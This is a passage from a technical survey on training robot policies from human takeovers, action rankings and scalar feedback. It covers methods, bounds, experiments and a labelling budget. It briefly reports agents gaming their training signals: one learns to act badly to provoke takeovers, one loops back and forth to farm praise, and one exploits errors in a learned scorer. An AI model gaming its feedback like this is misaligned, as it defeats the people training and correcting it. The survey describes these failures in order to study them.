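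Previews most clearly improved how the robots moved. Corrections that start after an error show the robot how to recover, but it may then make recovery movements when nothing is wrong. Policies that imitated ordinary corrections made 214 of these unnecessary movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 for policies that imitated previewed corrections.

### Turning takeovers into action values

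Proxy Value Propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, trains a critic to give the person's action $a^h$ a value of +1 and the overridden robot action $a^r$ a value of −1. For each pair, the loss is

$$\big(Q(s,a^h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a^r)+1\big)^2.$$

Expanding this expression produces the term $-2\,[Q(s,a^h)-Q(s,a^r)]$, which pushes the two values apart as a comparison would. The squared terms keep the values from growing without limit.

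The critic also learns from steps without a takeover. For every recorded step, training moves *Q*(*s*, *a*) towards $\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, the usual reinforcement learning target with the reward removed. The policy then learns to choose actions with high values. The method is reward-free in the loosest sense, which is that no reward enters the calculation.

This second rule spreads information beyond the takeovers, but it can reward an error. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot's error leads to a state where the supervisor takes over. The supervisor's action there is worth 1, so the target for the error is 0.9, and only the action that the supervisor overrode gets −1.

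Peng and colleagues explain why it doesn't work to give human actions a reward of +1 and overridden ones −1 and then run ordinary reinforcement learning, though this seems simpler. The robot never carries out the overridden action, so the learner has no data on what state would have followed and can't calculate the action's value. It can use only the +1 rewards, which arrive whenever a person is in control. The agent therefore learns to act badly so that people will take over. In a preliminary experiment, it learned nothing useful no matter how much people helped.

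People used a gamepad, steering wheel or keyboard to supervise agents trained with Proxy Value Propagation in a grid world, two driving simulators and the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. After the same number of steps, these agents did much better than those trained by conventional reinforcement learning. In a user study, participants found the method easier to use than other methods that rely on human takeovers.

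### Correcting a critic that learns from rewards

PACT addresses misplaced credit in a system that does have a reward, which the robot receives when it completes the task. If a person rescues the robot and the task then succeeds, ordinary training credits every earlier step, including the mistake.

PACT first looks for the mistake, using a network trained on 20 demonstrations to estimate from camera images and the arm's position how much of the task the robot has completed. If estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 (on a scale from 0 to 1) within four steps, PACT marks the start of a faulty segment. The segment ends when progress starts to rise steadily again, or just before the takeover if it doesn't.

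The system then checks whether the critic agrees with the person at the moment of the takeover, $t_h$:

$$A_{\text{cf}}=\max\big(Q(s_{t_h},a^{r})-Q(s_{t_h},a^{h}),\,0\big).$$

Suppose the critic assigns a value of 0.7 to the robot's action and 0.5 to the person's. PACT subtracts the 0.2 gap from the critic's training targets in the faulty segment, with more weight on later steps: 0.2 at the end, about 0.04 in the middle and 0.01 at the start. If the critic already assigns the person's action a higher value, PACT leaves the targets unchanged, so they don't penalize the earlier mistake. A separate term moves the policy's average action towards the person's action and away from the robot's.

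Human operators corrected a real robot arm on five tasks. PACT's average success rate was 82.5 per cent, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, a leading method that learns from the same kinds of data without these corrections. On the hardest task, moving a part from one peg to another, PACT's success rate was 62.5 per cent and HIL-SERL's was 10 per cent. People controlled the robot for 32.3 per cent of training steps with PACT and 47.1 per cent with HIL-SERL.

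In a test on one task, inserting a block into a slot, the success rate after 30 minutes of training was 90 per cent with the full method, 80 per cent without the term that acts on the policy and 60 per cent without the correction to the critic. Finding the faulty segment and lowering its value therefore seemed to matter most. The segments that PACT marked looked like errors, because the arm moved at 64 to 83 degrees to the direction of the nearest demonstration, compared with 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. Liu and colleagues warn that the progress estimate may fail on tasks that involve repetition or moving backwards.

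The correction is also rough. In the marked segments, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the eventual return on all five tasks, while PACT's critic underestimated it on all five and had the larger error on four. Underestimating the return isn't necessarily a fault, because the eventual return includes the benefit of the person's intervention.

### Steering an unchanged policy with a preference score

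PreferenceFlow leaves the robot's policy unchanged and trains a second network, *F*(*s*, *a*), to score action chunks. It does this by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to pairs of human and robot chunks. The policy produces each chunk by refining random noise in several steps. At every step, PreferenceFlow nudges the chunk in the direction that raises its score.

*F* is close to a reward model. It is a separate network trained on comparisons, and the robot looks for actions that *F* scores highly while staying near its original policy. Tang and colleagues motivate the method with the same objective as the reward-model approach, with *F* in place of the reward. Unlike that approach, the method uses no reinforcement learning, and *F* scores only short chunks, without predicting a return. If each chunk counts as a complete decision, *F* acts as a reward model, and the robot can exploit its errors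 in the same way.

In the experiments, a scoring network trained on the comparisons alone made the robot unstable. When the researchers weakened the steering until the robot was stable, it succeeded no more often than without steering. Adding two penalties made the method work. One discourages scores that change too sharply, and the other keeps the score nearly flat around actions from expert demonstrations.

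With both additions, PreferenceFlow succeeded in 90.5 per cent of 200 trials on four real tasks: inserting Ethernet, USB and SATA connectors and a charger. It learned from 50 episodes per task, each with two to five seconds of human control. The unchanged policy succeeded in 69 per cent of trials, and a policy trained to imitate the corrections succeeded in 84.5 per cent. PreferenceFlow succeeded in only 12 more trials than the imitation policy, so chance could explain the difference. When the researchers randomly reversed labels, success fell to 63.5 per cent.

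Sampling five chunks and taking the highest-scoring one gave 92 per cent. This is a safer way to use the score, because the robot chooses only among actions that its original policy proposed.

In a takeover, the preferred action always comes from a person and the rejected one always comes from the robot, so any network of this kind could learn to recognise human movement instead of good movement. Tang and colleagues suspect that this happened in a version that processed the whole chunk at once, which reached only 77 per cent. The better version scores each action in the chunk separately, which hides some of the overall style.

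### What one pair leaves open

Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues (2026), in *From Action Labels to Sets*, object that one pair of actions provides very little information when actions are continuous. Suppose the robot steers at 0 degrees (straight ahead) and the supervisor corrects it to 10. A policy is consistent with this comparison if it makes 10 degrees more probable than 0, even if it gives most of its probability to −40. The problem is greatest for policies that can represent distributions of almost any shape. It is smaller for a policy with a single peak of fixed width, because the peak must be above 5 degrees to make 10 more probable than 0.

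Their method, CLIC, turns each correction into a *desired action set*, a region that should contain at least one good action. When the person gives a complete action, the region can be a ball around it:

$$\big\{a:\ \|a-a^h\|\le(1-\varepsilon)\,\|a^r-a^h\|\big\}.$$

With ε = 0.5, the correction from 0 to 10 degrees gives a set from 5 to 15. If the robot later steers at 14 degrees in the same state and the supervisor corrects it to 9, the new set runs from 6.5 to 11.5, which narrows the choice. Training raises the total probability that the policy gives to each set. The policy can choose any action in the set, whereas imitation requires it to match the person's exact action. CLIC fits no reward model or critic, so its only score is part of the policy itself.

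When a person indicates only a direction, such as "further left", CLIC replaces the ball with a cone-shaped region that opens in that direction. The ball is unsuitable here because its centre is just a small step from the robot's action, and the best action may lie far beyond it.

Li and colleagues tested the methods on four simulated tasks, with a program as the teacher. The table gives average success rates in per cent. Diffusion Policy is an imitation method, and the version of Proxy Value Propagation tested here uses the same flexible type of policy as CLIC.

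| Corrections | CLIC, cone | CLIC, ball | Diffusion Policy | Proxy Value Propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 95.4 | 97.4 | 96.0 | 6.6 |
| Random errors | 90.6 | 93.3 | 34.0 | 3.9 |
| Direction wrong by 45 degrees | 88.4 | 96.0 | 39.9 | 0.0 |
| Direction only | 93.3 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 6.6 |

Pairs alone clearly didn't provide enough information here. The driving results of Peng and colleagues are consistent with this, because they trained a different type of policy that outputs a single action. The two methods that use pairs successfully on real robots get the missing information from demonstrations. Jiang and colleagues keep imitating demonstrations during training, and Tang and colleagues use them to flatten the score.

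CLIC also worked with human teachers on real robots. On the hardest version of a task of pushing a T-shaped block into a U-shaped one, CLIC succeeded from eight of ten starting positions, and Diffusion Policy from three. In a ball-catching task too fast for people to demonstrate, the teacher gave only directions, sometimes for the arm and sometimes for the gripper. The robot learned to catch the ball within two attempts every time, and on the first attempt 40 per cent of the time.

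The size of the set has to suit the teacher's accuracy. When the teacher's directions were wrong by 45 degrees, success fell if the cone's opening angle was below 90 degrees, because the best action could then lie outside the cone. A cone that was too wide included too many bad actions.

### Clumsy and wrong corrections

A clumsy correction can still give a valid comparison. If the best steering angle is 10 degrees and the supervisor overshoots to 15, imitation teaches the robot to overshoot, whereas the comparison requires only that 15 be better than the robot's own choice of 0. *OHP-RL* (2026) reports a test of this with a robot that moves a sandbag. When people guided the robot close to the right path, a preference-based method and an imitation-based one did almost equally well. When people only moved the robot to a safe area, the imitation-based method became highly unstable, while the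 preference-based method remained much steadier.

If the supervisor takes over by mistake and does something worse than the robot would have done, the comparison is wrong. The ordinary pairwise loss handles such errors badly because it gives the most weight to pairs where the policy's ranking differs most from the label. As the policy improves, its ranking moves further from the incorrect label, so the loss gives that pair more weight.

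*RoDiF* replaces this loss with a form of voting. Each comparison counts as a vote for the policies that agree with it, and the method accepts a policy that wins enough votes, even if it violates some comparisons. If $\Delta_i$ is the policy's score for the preferred action minus its score for the rejected one, the loss is, apart from scaling factors,

$$-\log\sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i)-(1-\rho)N\right),$$

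where *N* is the number of comparisons and ρ is the share of wrong labels that the developer wants to allow for. With ten comparisons and ρ = 0.3, a policy needs about seven votes. A pair that the policy strongly disagrees with has almost no influence, because σ is nearly flat there. If the score difference is −6, the slope is 0.002, whereas the corresponding weight in the ordinary loss is 0.998.

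The experiments used five simulated robot tasks, and a rule rather than a person supplied the labels. In one task, the robot could pass obstacles on either side, and the rule preferred the left. The original policy went left 20 per cent of the time. After training with *RoDiF*, the rate was 88 per cent with correct labels, 86 per cent with one in five labels reversed and 84 per cent with three in ten reversed. With SimPO, another direct method, the rate fell from 43 per cent with correct labels to 9 per cent with one in five reversed. *RoDiF* had a smaller effect on a sorting task, where it raised the preferred behaviour from 23 per cent to 38 per cent with correct labels and to 33 per cent with three in ten reversed.

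The obstacle result depends on knowing roughly how many labels are wrong. The researchers set ρ based on how many labels they had reversed, and found that it should match or slightly exceed the true share of wrong labels. A developer would have to estimate that share, perhaps by asking a second person to review some of the takeovers.

These labels also compared whole trajectories, and their errors were random, so the experiments don't directly test mistaken takeovers. People tend to repeat their mistakes. If a supervisor always takes over when the robot correctly slows down near a doorway, most votes about that situation will be wrong, and the voting rule can't correct them.

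## How many rankings are needed

Three quantities matter when learning from rankings: the number of answers people give, the minutes they spend giving them, and the number of steps the agent takes in its environment to produce the situations they judge. Reducing one often increases another. For example, ranking four actions takes longer than making a single comparison, but fewer rankings may be enough. Most of the mathematical results cover only the number of answers, so a developer has to work out the minutes and steps separately.

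### What one ranking contains

Four actions have 24 possible orders, so identifying the supervisor's order takes about 4.6 bits (log₂ 24). A comparison of two actions has two possible answers, so it provides at most one bit. No procedure can therefore guarantee finding the full order in fewer than five comparisons, even if the supervisor never makes a mistake.

Five comparisons are always enough to rank four actions. At the doorway, the supervisor could compare asking with the lift, then waiting with pushing, and then the two winners, asking and waiting. Asking wins again, so it is the best action. Finding the best action always takes at least three comparisons, because each of the other three actions has to lose at least once. The supervisor has also ranked waiting above pushing, so only the lift's place is still unknown, and finding it takes at most two more comparisons.

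The six pairs in a ranking of four actions are not independent evidence, because some pairs imply others. If the lift is above waiting and waiting is above pushing, the lift must be above pushing. One mistake can also affect several pairs. A supervisor who misreads the first option and puts asking last reverses three of them. According to *Beyond Pairwise* (2025), the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, converted each ranking into all its pairs. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) points out that this conversion keeps the data but discards the ranking's joint structure. A developer who treats the pairs as independent will underestimate the uncertainty in the results. Splitting a ranking's pairs between the training and test sets also makes a policy look better than it is, because the training pairs can imply the test answers.

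The Plackett–Luce model gives a more accurate estimate of how many pairwise comparisons a ranking is equivalent to. If *m* actions are equally good, picking one as the best provides as much statistical information about their scores as 2(*m* − 1)/*m* independent comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Ranking four actions means choosing the best of four, then of the remaining three, then of the remaining two, so it is equivalent to 1.5 + 1.33 + 1, or about 3.8, comparisons.

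| Actions shown | Pairs in the ranking | Worth of picking the best | Worth of a full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 28 | 1.8 | 10.6 |

Picking only the best action is never worth more than two comparisons, however long the list. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) proves a related result for a learner that chooses which options to show. If people name only the winner, the number of questions needed to find a nearly best option grows at the same rate for long lists as for pairs, but ranked answers reduce that number. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) proves that ranking longer lists also helps when a learner has to generalise across situations. In its bound, the policy's shortfall after *T* rankings of *K* options is proportional to 1/√(*TK*),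 so ranking four options instead of two halves the number of questions needed to reach the same bound.

### Noise and near ties

People's answers are noisy, and the noise matters most when two actions are almost equally good. The table shows how many independent answers about one pair are needed for the majority to be right 95 per cent of the time.

| Chance that one answer is right | Answers needed |
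|---|---|
| 90% | 3 |
| 73% | 11 |
| 60% | about 65 |
| 55% | about 270 |

Halving a small margin over 50 per cent quadruples the number of answers. The same rule appears in *PAC Battling Bandits*, where finding an option within ε of the best among *n* options takes on the order of

$$\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

comparisons, with δ the allowed chance of failure. Finding a nearly correct order of all the options costs only slightly more. *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences* (2018) gives a bound with ln(*n*/δ) in place of ln(1/δ), which for four actions and a 5 per cent chance of failure is about one and a half times as large.

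A developer rarely needs 270 answers about one pair, because the policy also learns from answers about similar states. It also makes little difference which of two nearly equal actions the robot takes, so it is sensible to decide in advance how large a loss would matter and to stop asking about smaller differences. Repeated answers from one supervisor are not independent, because people tend to repeat their mistakes.

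### Comparing actions or trajectories

Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a theoretical reason to ask about actions instead of whole trajectories. They calculate how many answers are enough to bring a policy's expected return within ε of the best possible. Leaving out constants, logarithms and factors for the length of the task, the numbers are

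$$N_{\text{trajectory}}\approx\frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N_{\text{action}}\approx\frac{\kappa_{\text{adv}}^2d^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where *d* is the number of features that describe a state and action, and $N_{\text{action}}$ is the number of answers for each time step. The other two quantities are

$$\kappa=2+e^{r_{\max}}+e^{-r_{\max}},\qquad \kappa_{\text{adv}}=2+e^{B_{\text{adv}}}+e^{-B_{\text{adv}}}.$$

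Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest total reward of any trajectory, and $B_{\text{adv}}$ is the most that one wrong action can reduce the total reward of an agent that acts optimally afterwards. $B_{\text{adv}}$ is never larger than $r_{\max}$ and is often much smaller, because an agent can usually recover from one mistake. If the largest total reward is 10 and the worst single mistake reduces the total by 2, $\kappa^2$ is about 490 million and $\kappa^2_{\text{adv}}$ is about 91.

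The exponential comes from the flat ends of the Bradley–Terry curve. Suppose two trajectories are worth 8 and 10, and people compare each with a trajectory worth 0. The one worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons, and the one worth 10 about once in 22,000. Telling them apart this way takes thousands of answers, even though people would choose the better one 88 per cent of the time if they compared the two directly. Single actions usually differ by less, so the comparisons stay on the steeper part of the curve, where a change in score noticeably changes the probability of each answer.

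The full bounds, which count the answers for all time steps together, also depend on the number of steps. With the other quantities fixed, they grow with its fifth power for trajectory comparisons and its third power for action comparisons.

For action comparisons, the method works as follows:

1. Before asking anyone, find pairs of policies that would produce comparisons unlike those already planned.
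2. Run one policy of each pair to reach a state, then sample one action from each policy there.
3. Collect people's answers to all the comparisons in one batch.
4. For each time step, fit an advantage function to the answers.
5. In every state, take the action with the highest fitted advantage.

The method fits a score for actions without a reward model or any reinforcement learning afterwards. Its trajectory version instead fits a reward function and then plans with it.

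When the comparisons are planned first, the trajectory version for a finite set of states needs more environment steps as the number of states and actions grows, but not more human answers. People also never have to wait for the agent to learn.

The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: people judge each action by its best continuation, their choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, and the advantage is a weighted sum of known features. For simplicity, Zhan and colleagues also assume in the action version that the learner already knows how actions lead to new states. Both formulas are upper limits, so the ratio between them doesn't show how many answers a real project would save. Both formulas also require one unit of reward to affect people's choices equally in both kinds of comparison. People who watch two long recordings may be less sensitive to small differences, which would make κ smaller.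 The benefit of comparing actions disappears if one action can ruin the whole task, such as driving down the stairs.

The exponential growth can be avoided even when people compare complete results. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied language models that give one answer to each prompt in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. Their algorithm compares the current policy's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Once the policy learns to beat this opponent, the policy becomes the next opponent and the process repeats. The number of answers needed then grows with the seventh power of the reward range, which is still fast but not exponential.

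Chen and colleagues compared two ways of choosing pairs of answers for DPO, using a reward model as the labeller. When both answers came from the latest policy, the trained model beat the original one 91 per cent of the time after three rounds. When one answer always came from the original model, the trained model won 89 per cent of the time, but its average reward was substantially lower. Comparisons with a weak alternative soon stop being informative, so the supervisor should give most of their time to serious candidates and only occasionally include an obviously bad action.

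### Asking only when the answer could change the action

A robot that already knows what to do doesn't need another ranking. Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries*, turn this idea into an algorithm for a series of separate decisions. In each state, the learner does the following:

1. Keep every preference function that is close enough to the learner's earlier predictions in the states where it asked a question. A preference function predicts how strongly a person prefers one action to another.
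2. Find the best action according to each remaining function.
3. If all the functions agree on the best action, take it without asking.
4. If they disagree, choose two of the candidate actions at random and ask the person to compare them.

At first, the learner chooses uniformly among the candidates. Once its estimated losses reach a limit, it favours those that look better. The functions may still disagree about the lower-ranked actions. If they all put asking first but differ on whether the lift ranks above waiting, the robot doesn't request a ranking, because the answer wouldn't change what it does.

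The method fits preferences between actions instead of a reward. It assumes these preferences contain no cycles, so every state has a best action.

Two quantities determine how often the learner asks. The gap Δ is the smallest amount by which the best action is preferred to any other, over all states. The *eluder dimension*, written *D* here, is roughly the longest series of questions in which earlier answers never settle the next one. It is small for simple functions and can be large for flexible ones. With *A* actions and *T* decisions, and leaving out logarithms and a factor for how hard the preference function is to learn, the bounds are

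$$\text{regret}\lesssim\min\Big\{\sqrt{AT},\ \frac{A^2D}{\Delta}\Big\},\qquad \text{queries}\lesssim\min\Big\{T,\ \frac{A^3D^2}{\Delta^2}\Big\}.$$

Regret is again the total loss from choosing worse actions. When the gap is large, the second limit on the queries hardly depends on *T*, so a robot that makes a million decisions needs few more answers than one that makes 100,000. When the gap is tiny, the only limit is one question per decision. Sekhari and colleagues prove that any algorithm whose regret never grows faster than √(*AT*) must, on some problem, ask about a fixed share of all decisions.

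Near ties are therefore the main weakness of active querying. If asking and the lift are equally good, the remaining functions may never agree, and the learner will keep requesting rankings for a choice that doesn't matter. A more general bound adds a term that grows with the square of the number of nearly tied decisions. A developer can avoid these requests by treating actions as equal once their predicted difference is small enough.

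For tasks with many steps, the algorithm runs a separate copy for each time step, which multiplies both bounds by the number of steps. It assumes that people judge each action as if they themselves would take over afterwards, which differs from the three readings of "better" discussed earlier. This assumption also allows the agent to do better than the person ranking the actions. For example, someone who always takes the stairs may recognise that the lift would have been a better start, and the agent can learn this without seeing them take it.

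The paper contains no experiments. Keeping every plausible preference function is impractical for neural networks, but a developer could train several rankers on different samples of the data and ask a person for a ranking when the rankers' top actions differ. The guarantee would no longer hold, because the rankers might all make the same mistake.

### Choosing which states people rank

Active querying needs people to be available while the agent learns. A developer who prefers to collect all the rankings at once can use *optimal design*, a statistical method for choosing the most informative measurements in advance. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues extend it to ranked lists in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*.

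Each list contains the actions available in one state, and a vector of features describes each action. Let $A_i$ be the matrix whose columns are the differences between the feature vectors in list *i*. The method chooses the share π(*i*) of questions to spend on each list so as to maximise

$$\log\det\Big(\sum_i\pi(i)\,A_iA_i^{\top}\Big).$$

The determinant is large when the questions cover all the directions in which actions can differ. Mukherjee and colleagues extend a theorem from single measurements to lists, showing that maximising the determinant also minimises the largest uncertainty about any list.

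Suppose a developer has 1,000 recorded scenes. In 999 of them, the actions differ only in delay, and in one they differ only in the risk of falling down the stairs. Random selection would show the stairs in one of every 1,000 questions on average. With two actions per scene and features on the same scale, the optimal design uses half the questions for the stairs, because no other scene provides information about that risk. With *d* features, the optimal design never needs more than *d*(*d* + 1)/2 different lists of actions, however many the developer has recorded.

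Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method with simulated rankings. On 2,000 questions with five answers each from Nectar, a data set of ranked language-model answers, 150 rankings chosen by the method gave as few ordering errors as 500 chosen by the best alternative. In a smaller artificial problem with four answers per question, 60 rankings did as well as 100. The simulated rankings followed the same Plackett–Luce model that the method fitted, which favours methods based on it. The benefit would be smaller if people ranked by other criteria or if the features omitted something important.

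The method fits a linear score and sorts the actions by it, so a robot could take the top one. The number of rankings needed for its theoretical guarantee grows with the list length $K$, by a factor of up to $K^4$. Mukherjee and colleagues trace this growth to an earlier error bound that may be too pessimistic, and a result from Lee and colleagues suggests that long lists are not the problem.

### Two experiments with fewer comparisons

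A developer who can collect only a fixed number of comparisons could compare every pair of actions in a few states, or one pair in each of many states. Fürnkranz and colleagues tried both on the pole-balancing problem with five actions, using comparisons from roll-outs. Five actions form ten pairs, so one version of their algorithm compared a single random pair per state in ten times as many states.

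For the same number of comparisons, policies succeeded about equally often whether the comparisons came from ranking all five actions in each state or from one pair per state. Using one pair per state took far more simulation, because rolling out two actions gives only one comparison, while rolling out five gives up to ten. Ranking more actions in each state also saves the supervisor time, because they have to understand every new scene before answering. Visiting more states is worthwhile if the existing scenes are too similar or if people can't rank all the actions.

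Yu compared ways to use fewer labels in the method that gives each action a win rate. With eight trajectories running at once, the full method compares all 28 pairs at every time step. One reduced version compared each trajectory with only one other at every step, which used about 15 per cent of the labels. Another compared all the pairs but only at every tenth step, and gave the actions in between the same advantage. A program produced the labels. The table shows each version's final return as a share of the full method's.

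| Task | Critic | One opponent, every step (15%) | All pairs, every tenth step (10%) | One opponent, every tenth step (1.5%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | No | 0.98 | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | No | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

On LunarLander, the choice made almost no difference. On HalfCheetah, the version without a critic kept its performance with 10 per cent of the labels when they covered all pairs of actions at a few steps. A single comparison gives an action an advantage of +1 or −1, which is very noisy, while comparing the action with seven others gives a more precise estimate. Skipping steps does little harm, because the outcome being compared changes little over ten steps. The version with a critic, however, lost performance, perhaps because its critic had too few comparisons to learn from.

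The two experiments differ on whether concentrating comparisons helps, probably because they use the answers differently. Fürnkranz and colleagues' ranker pools comparisons from all states, whereas Yu's method estimates each advantage from the comparisons at one moment and discards them after the update.

Ten per cent is still a lot of work for people. LunarLander training took two million steps, so even the reduced version used up to 700,000 comparisons, or about 25,000 rankings of eight trajectories. At one minute each, those rankings would take more than 400 hours. InstructGPT used only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback, according to Sekhari and colleagues.

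### A budget for a small project

Suppose a developer wants to train the delivery robot to choose among four actions and has recorded several thousand scenes. A supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand a scene and about five seconds for each comparison they make in their head. A single comparison takes 20 seconds, and ranking all four actions, which requires five comparisons, takes 40. In an hour, the supervisor can make 180 comparisons or 90 rankings, and the rankings are worth about 345 comparisons if the actions are close in quality. Ranking is therefore almost twice as efficient here, and it would remain more efficient as long as each ranking took less than about 76 seconds.

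| Stage | Rankings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot: 30 scenes, each ranked by three people | 90 | 1.0 |
| First round: 600 scenes chosen by optimal design | 600 | 6.7 |
| Repeats: 60 of those scenes, ranked again on another day | 60 | 0.7 |
| Second round: 300 scenes where several rankers disagree on the best action | 300 | 3.3 |
| Test: 100 new scenes, each ranked by three people | 300 | 3.3 |
| Total | 1,350 | 15.0 |

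The pilot replaces the assumed times with measured ones and shows how often people disagree. The repeated questions show how consistent each person is. If people often disagree about the best action, the developer should clarify the question before paying for more answers.

All the stages except the test provide training data. They yield 1,050 rankings containing 6,300 pairs, which are worth about 4,000 independent comparisons if the actions are close. The test scenes have to stay out of training. If the robot's top action matches the majority's in 85 of the 100 test scenes, its true rate of agreement is probably between 77 and 91 per cent, so comparing two similar policies would require a larger test.

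The robot also has to collect the 1,030 different scenes. If it meets a useful one every two minutes, this takes about 34 hours of driving, during which nobody has to rank anything. Judging the first 600 scenes by roll-outs, with ten for each action, would save the supervisor almost seven hours. It would also require 24,000 roll-outs, which is reasonable in a simulator but impractical in an office building.

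These numbers suit a simple ranker with a few dozen features. A large network trained on camera images might need many more rankings. The developer can check this before the second round by training on 150, 300 and 600 rankings and measuring agreement with people's rankings on scenes held out from the first round. If agreement is still rising clearly between 300 and 600, more rankings of the same kind are likely to help. If it has levelled off well below the rate at which people agree with each other, the money is better spent on improving the features or changing the model.

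## How ranked actions compare with reward-based feedback

Switching from rewards to ranked actions usually means that people compare actions instead of scoring them, and that training no longer fits a reward model. Either change can be made without the other, because a reward model can learn from rankings and a policy can learn directly from scores. Tesauro's backgammon networks agreed with him more often after training on comparisons than on scores, but that result is evidence only about the change from scoring to comparing.

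### Three ways to learn from scores

With scalar feedback, a person rates one behaviour at a time with a number or a good/bad signal. For example, a supervisor might press "+1" when a delivery robot heads for the lift. Using that number in training requires deciding how to interpret it.

Treating human feedback as a reward to accumulate is risky. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier work in which this produced *positive reward cycles*. For example, a robot that gets +1 whenever it approaches the lift could collect more reward by backing away and approaching again than by getting in. Three well-known methods interpret the feedback differently.

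| Method | Meaning of the signal | What training fits |
|---|---|---|
| TAMER | How good the action is | A function that predicts the signal |
| COACH | The action's advantage under the current policy | The policy |
| Policy shaping | Evidence that the action is right or wrong | A probability that each action is right |

TAMER predicts the person's signal for every action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't add up predictions for later steps, because the person already considers where an action leads when judging it. Praise for heading to the lift, for example, reflects where the lift goes. The prediction function is close to a reward model, but the agent maximises it only one step ahead. If the agent acts many times a second, TAMER spreads each signal over the actions just before it, to allow for the person's reaction time.

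COACH, the method of MacGlashan and colleagues, needs no prediction function. When the person gives feedback *f* on action *a* in state *s*, COACH changes the policy's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,f\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where η sets the size of the step. Positive feedback makes the action more probable and negative feedback makes it less probable. If *f* equals the action's advantage under the current policy, this is an ordinary policy gradient, and it converges to a policy that small changes can't improve.

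Policy shaping counts labels. Suppose each good/bad label is correct with probability *C*, independently of the others, and an action is initially as likely to be right as wrong. After $n_+$ good labels and $n_-$ bad ones, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{right})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}},\qquad \Delta=n_+-n_-.$$

With *C* = 0.8, three good labels and one bad one give a probability of 0.94. The agent combines these probabilities with a policy it learns from the environment's rewards.

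The choice of interpretation matters because people's scores depend on what the agent usually does. In the doorway example, taking the lift is worth −5. If the robot always waits, which is worth −9, the lift has an advantage of +4. Once the robot has learned to ask, which is worth −3, the lift's advantage falls to −2. A supervisor who judges by advantage will therefore praise the lift at first and criticise it later. COACH allows for this change, but TAMER treats both scores as measurements of the same quantity.

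MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people do this. Crowdworkers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, acceptably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same acceptable detour, and the researchers compared the feedback for its first step. On a scale from −50 to 50, the feedback averaged +9.8 if the dog had behaved badly earlier, −18.3 if acceptably and −10.8 if well.

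One of the researchers also trained a small wheeled robot. COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simplest but failed at the two that required combining separately trained parts, partly because new feedback undid earlier training. In one test, the trainer rewarded the robot many times for staying still near a ball, and later rewarded it once for the same thing. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered the reward it predicted for staying still, and the robot drove away.

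Rankings avoid this problem. Asking still ranks above the lift, and the lift above waiting, whichever action the robot usually chooses. A ranking can still go out of date if the robot's later behaviour changes. Rankings also cover actions the robot hasn't tried, whereas with all three scalar methods a person can comment on an action only after the robot has taken it.

### Stars against choices

*Interactive Robot Task Learning*, by Hindemith, Bruns and colleagues, reports the most direct test with people. Thirty people taught a humanoid robot, Pepper, to swing a ball on a string into a cup. One group rated each attempt from one to five stars, and the robot updated its movement after every ten ratings. The other group watched two attempts and chose the better one, which became the starting point for the next pair. Neither procedure fitted a reward model. Each session ended after 80 attempts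 or five successes in a row.

| Result | Stars | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts until the first success | 36.0 | 18.9 |
| Share of attempts that succeeded | 18% | 30% |
| Teaching time | 6.5 minutes | 7.2 minutes |

The difference in time was not statistically significant, but the other two were. In questionnaires, the groups didn't differ significantly in how demanding or usable they found the system.

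The two learning algorithms also differed, so Hindemith and colleagues ran both again with a camera in place of the person. The camera measured how close the ball came to the cup. Over 30 runs with each algorithm, the star-based one had a success rate of 25 per cent, compared with 19 per cent for the choice-based one. The choice-based algorithm was therefore not better in itself, and the researchers attribute its lead in the first study to the people using it. Part of that lead may come from the star scale, because people had only five levels to choose from, while the camera supplied exact distances.

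Another possible reason is that several people in the star group changed how they scored. In interviews, they said they first gave five stars to near misses, then reserved five stars for successes once they had seen one. Nobody in the other group reported changing strategy. Comparing attempts at this task is also closer to ranking actions than comparing trajectories is in most studies, because every attempt started with the ball hanging still and the robot chose the whole movement in advance.

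In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) measured how much people's scores shift, but did not test comparisons. (The first author is Hang Yu, not the Hao Yu of *Ordinal Credit Assignment*.) They asked 90 crowdworkers to judge a robot arm pressing a button, half with good/bad labels and half with scores from 0 to 10. Each person judged 100 short clips, then the same 100 again without being told they were repeats. Sessions took about half an hour in both groups.

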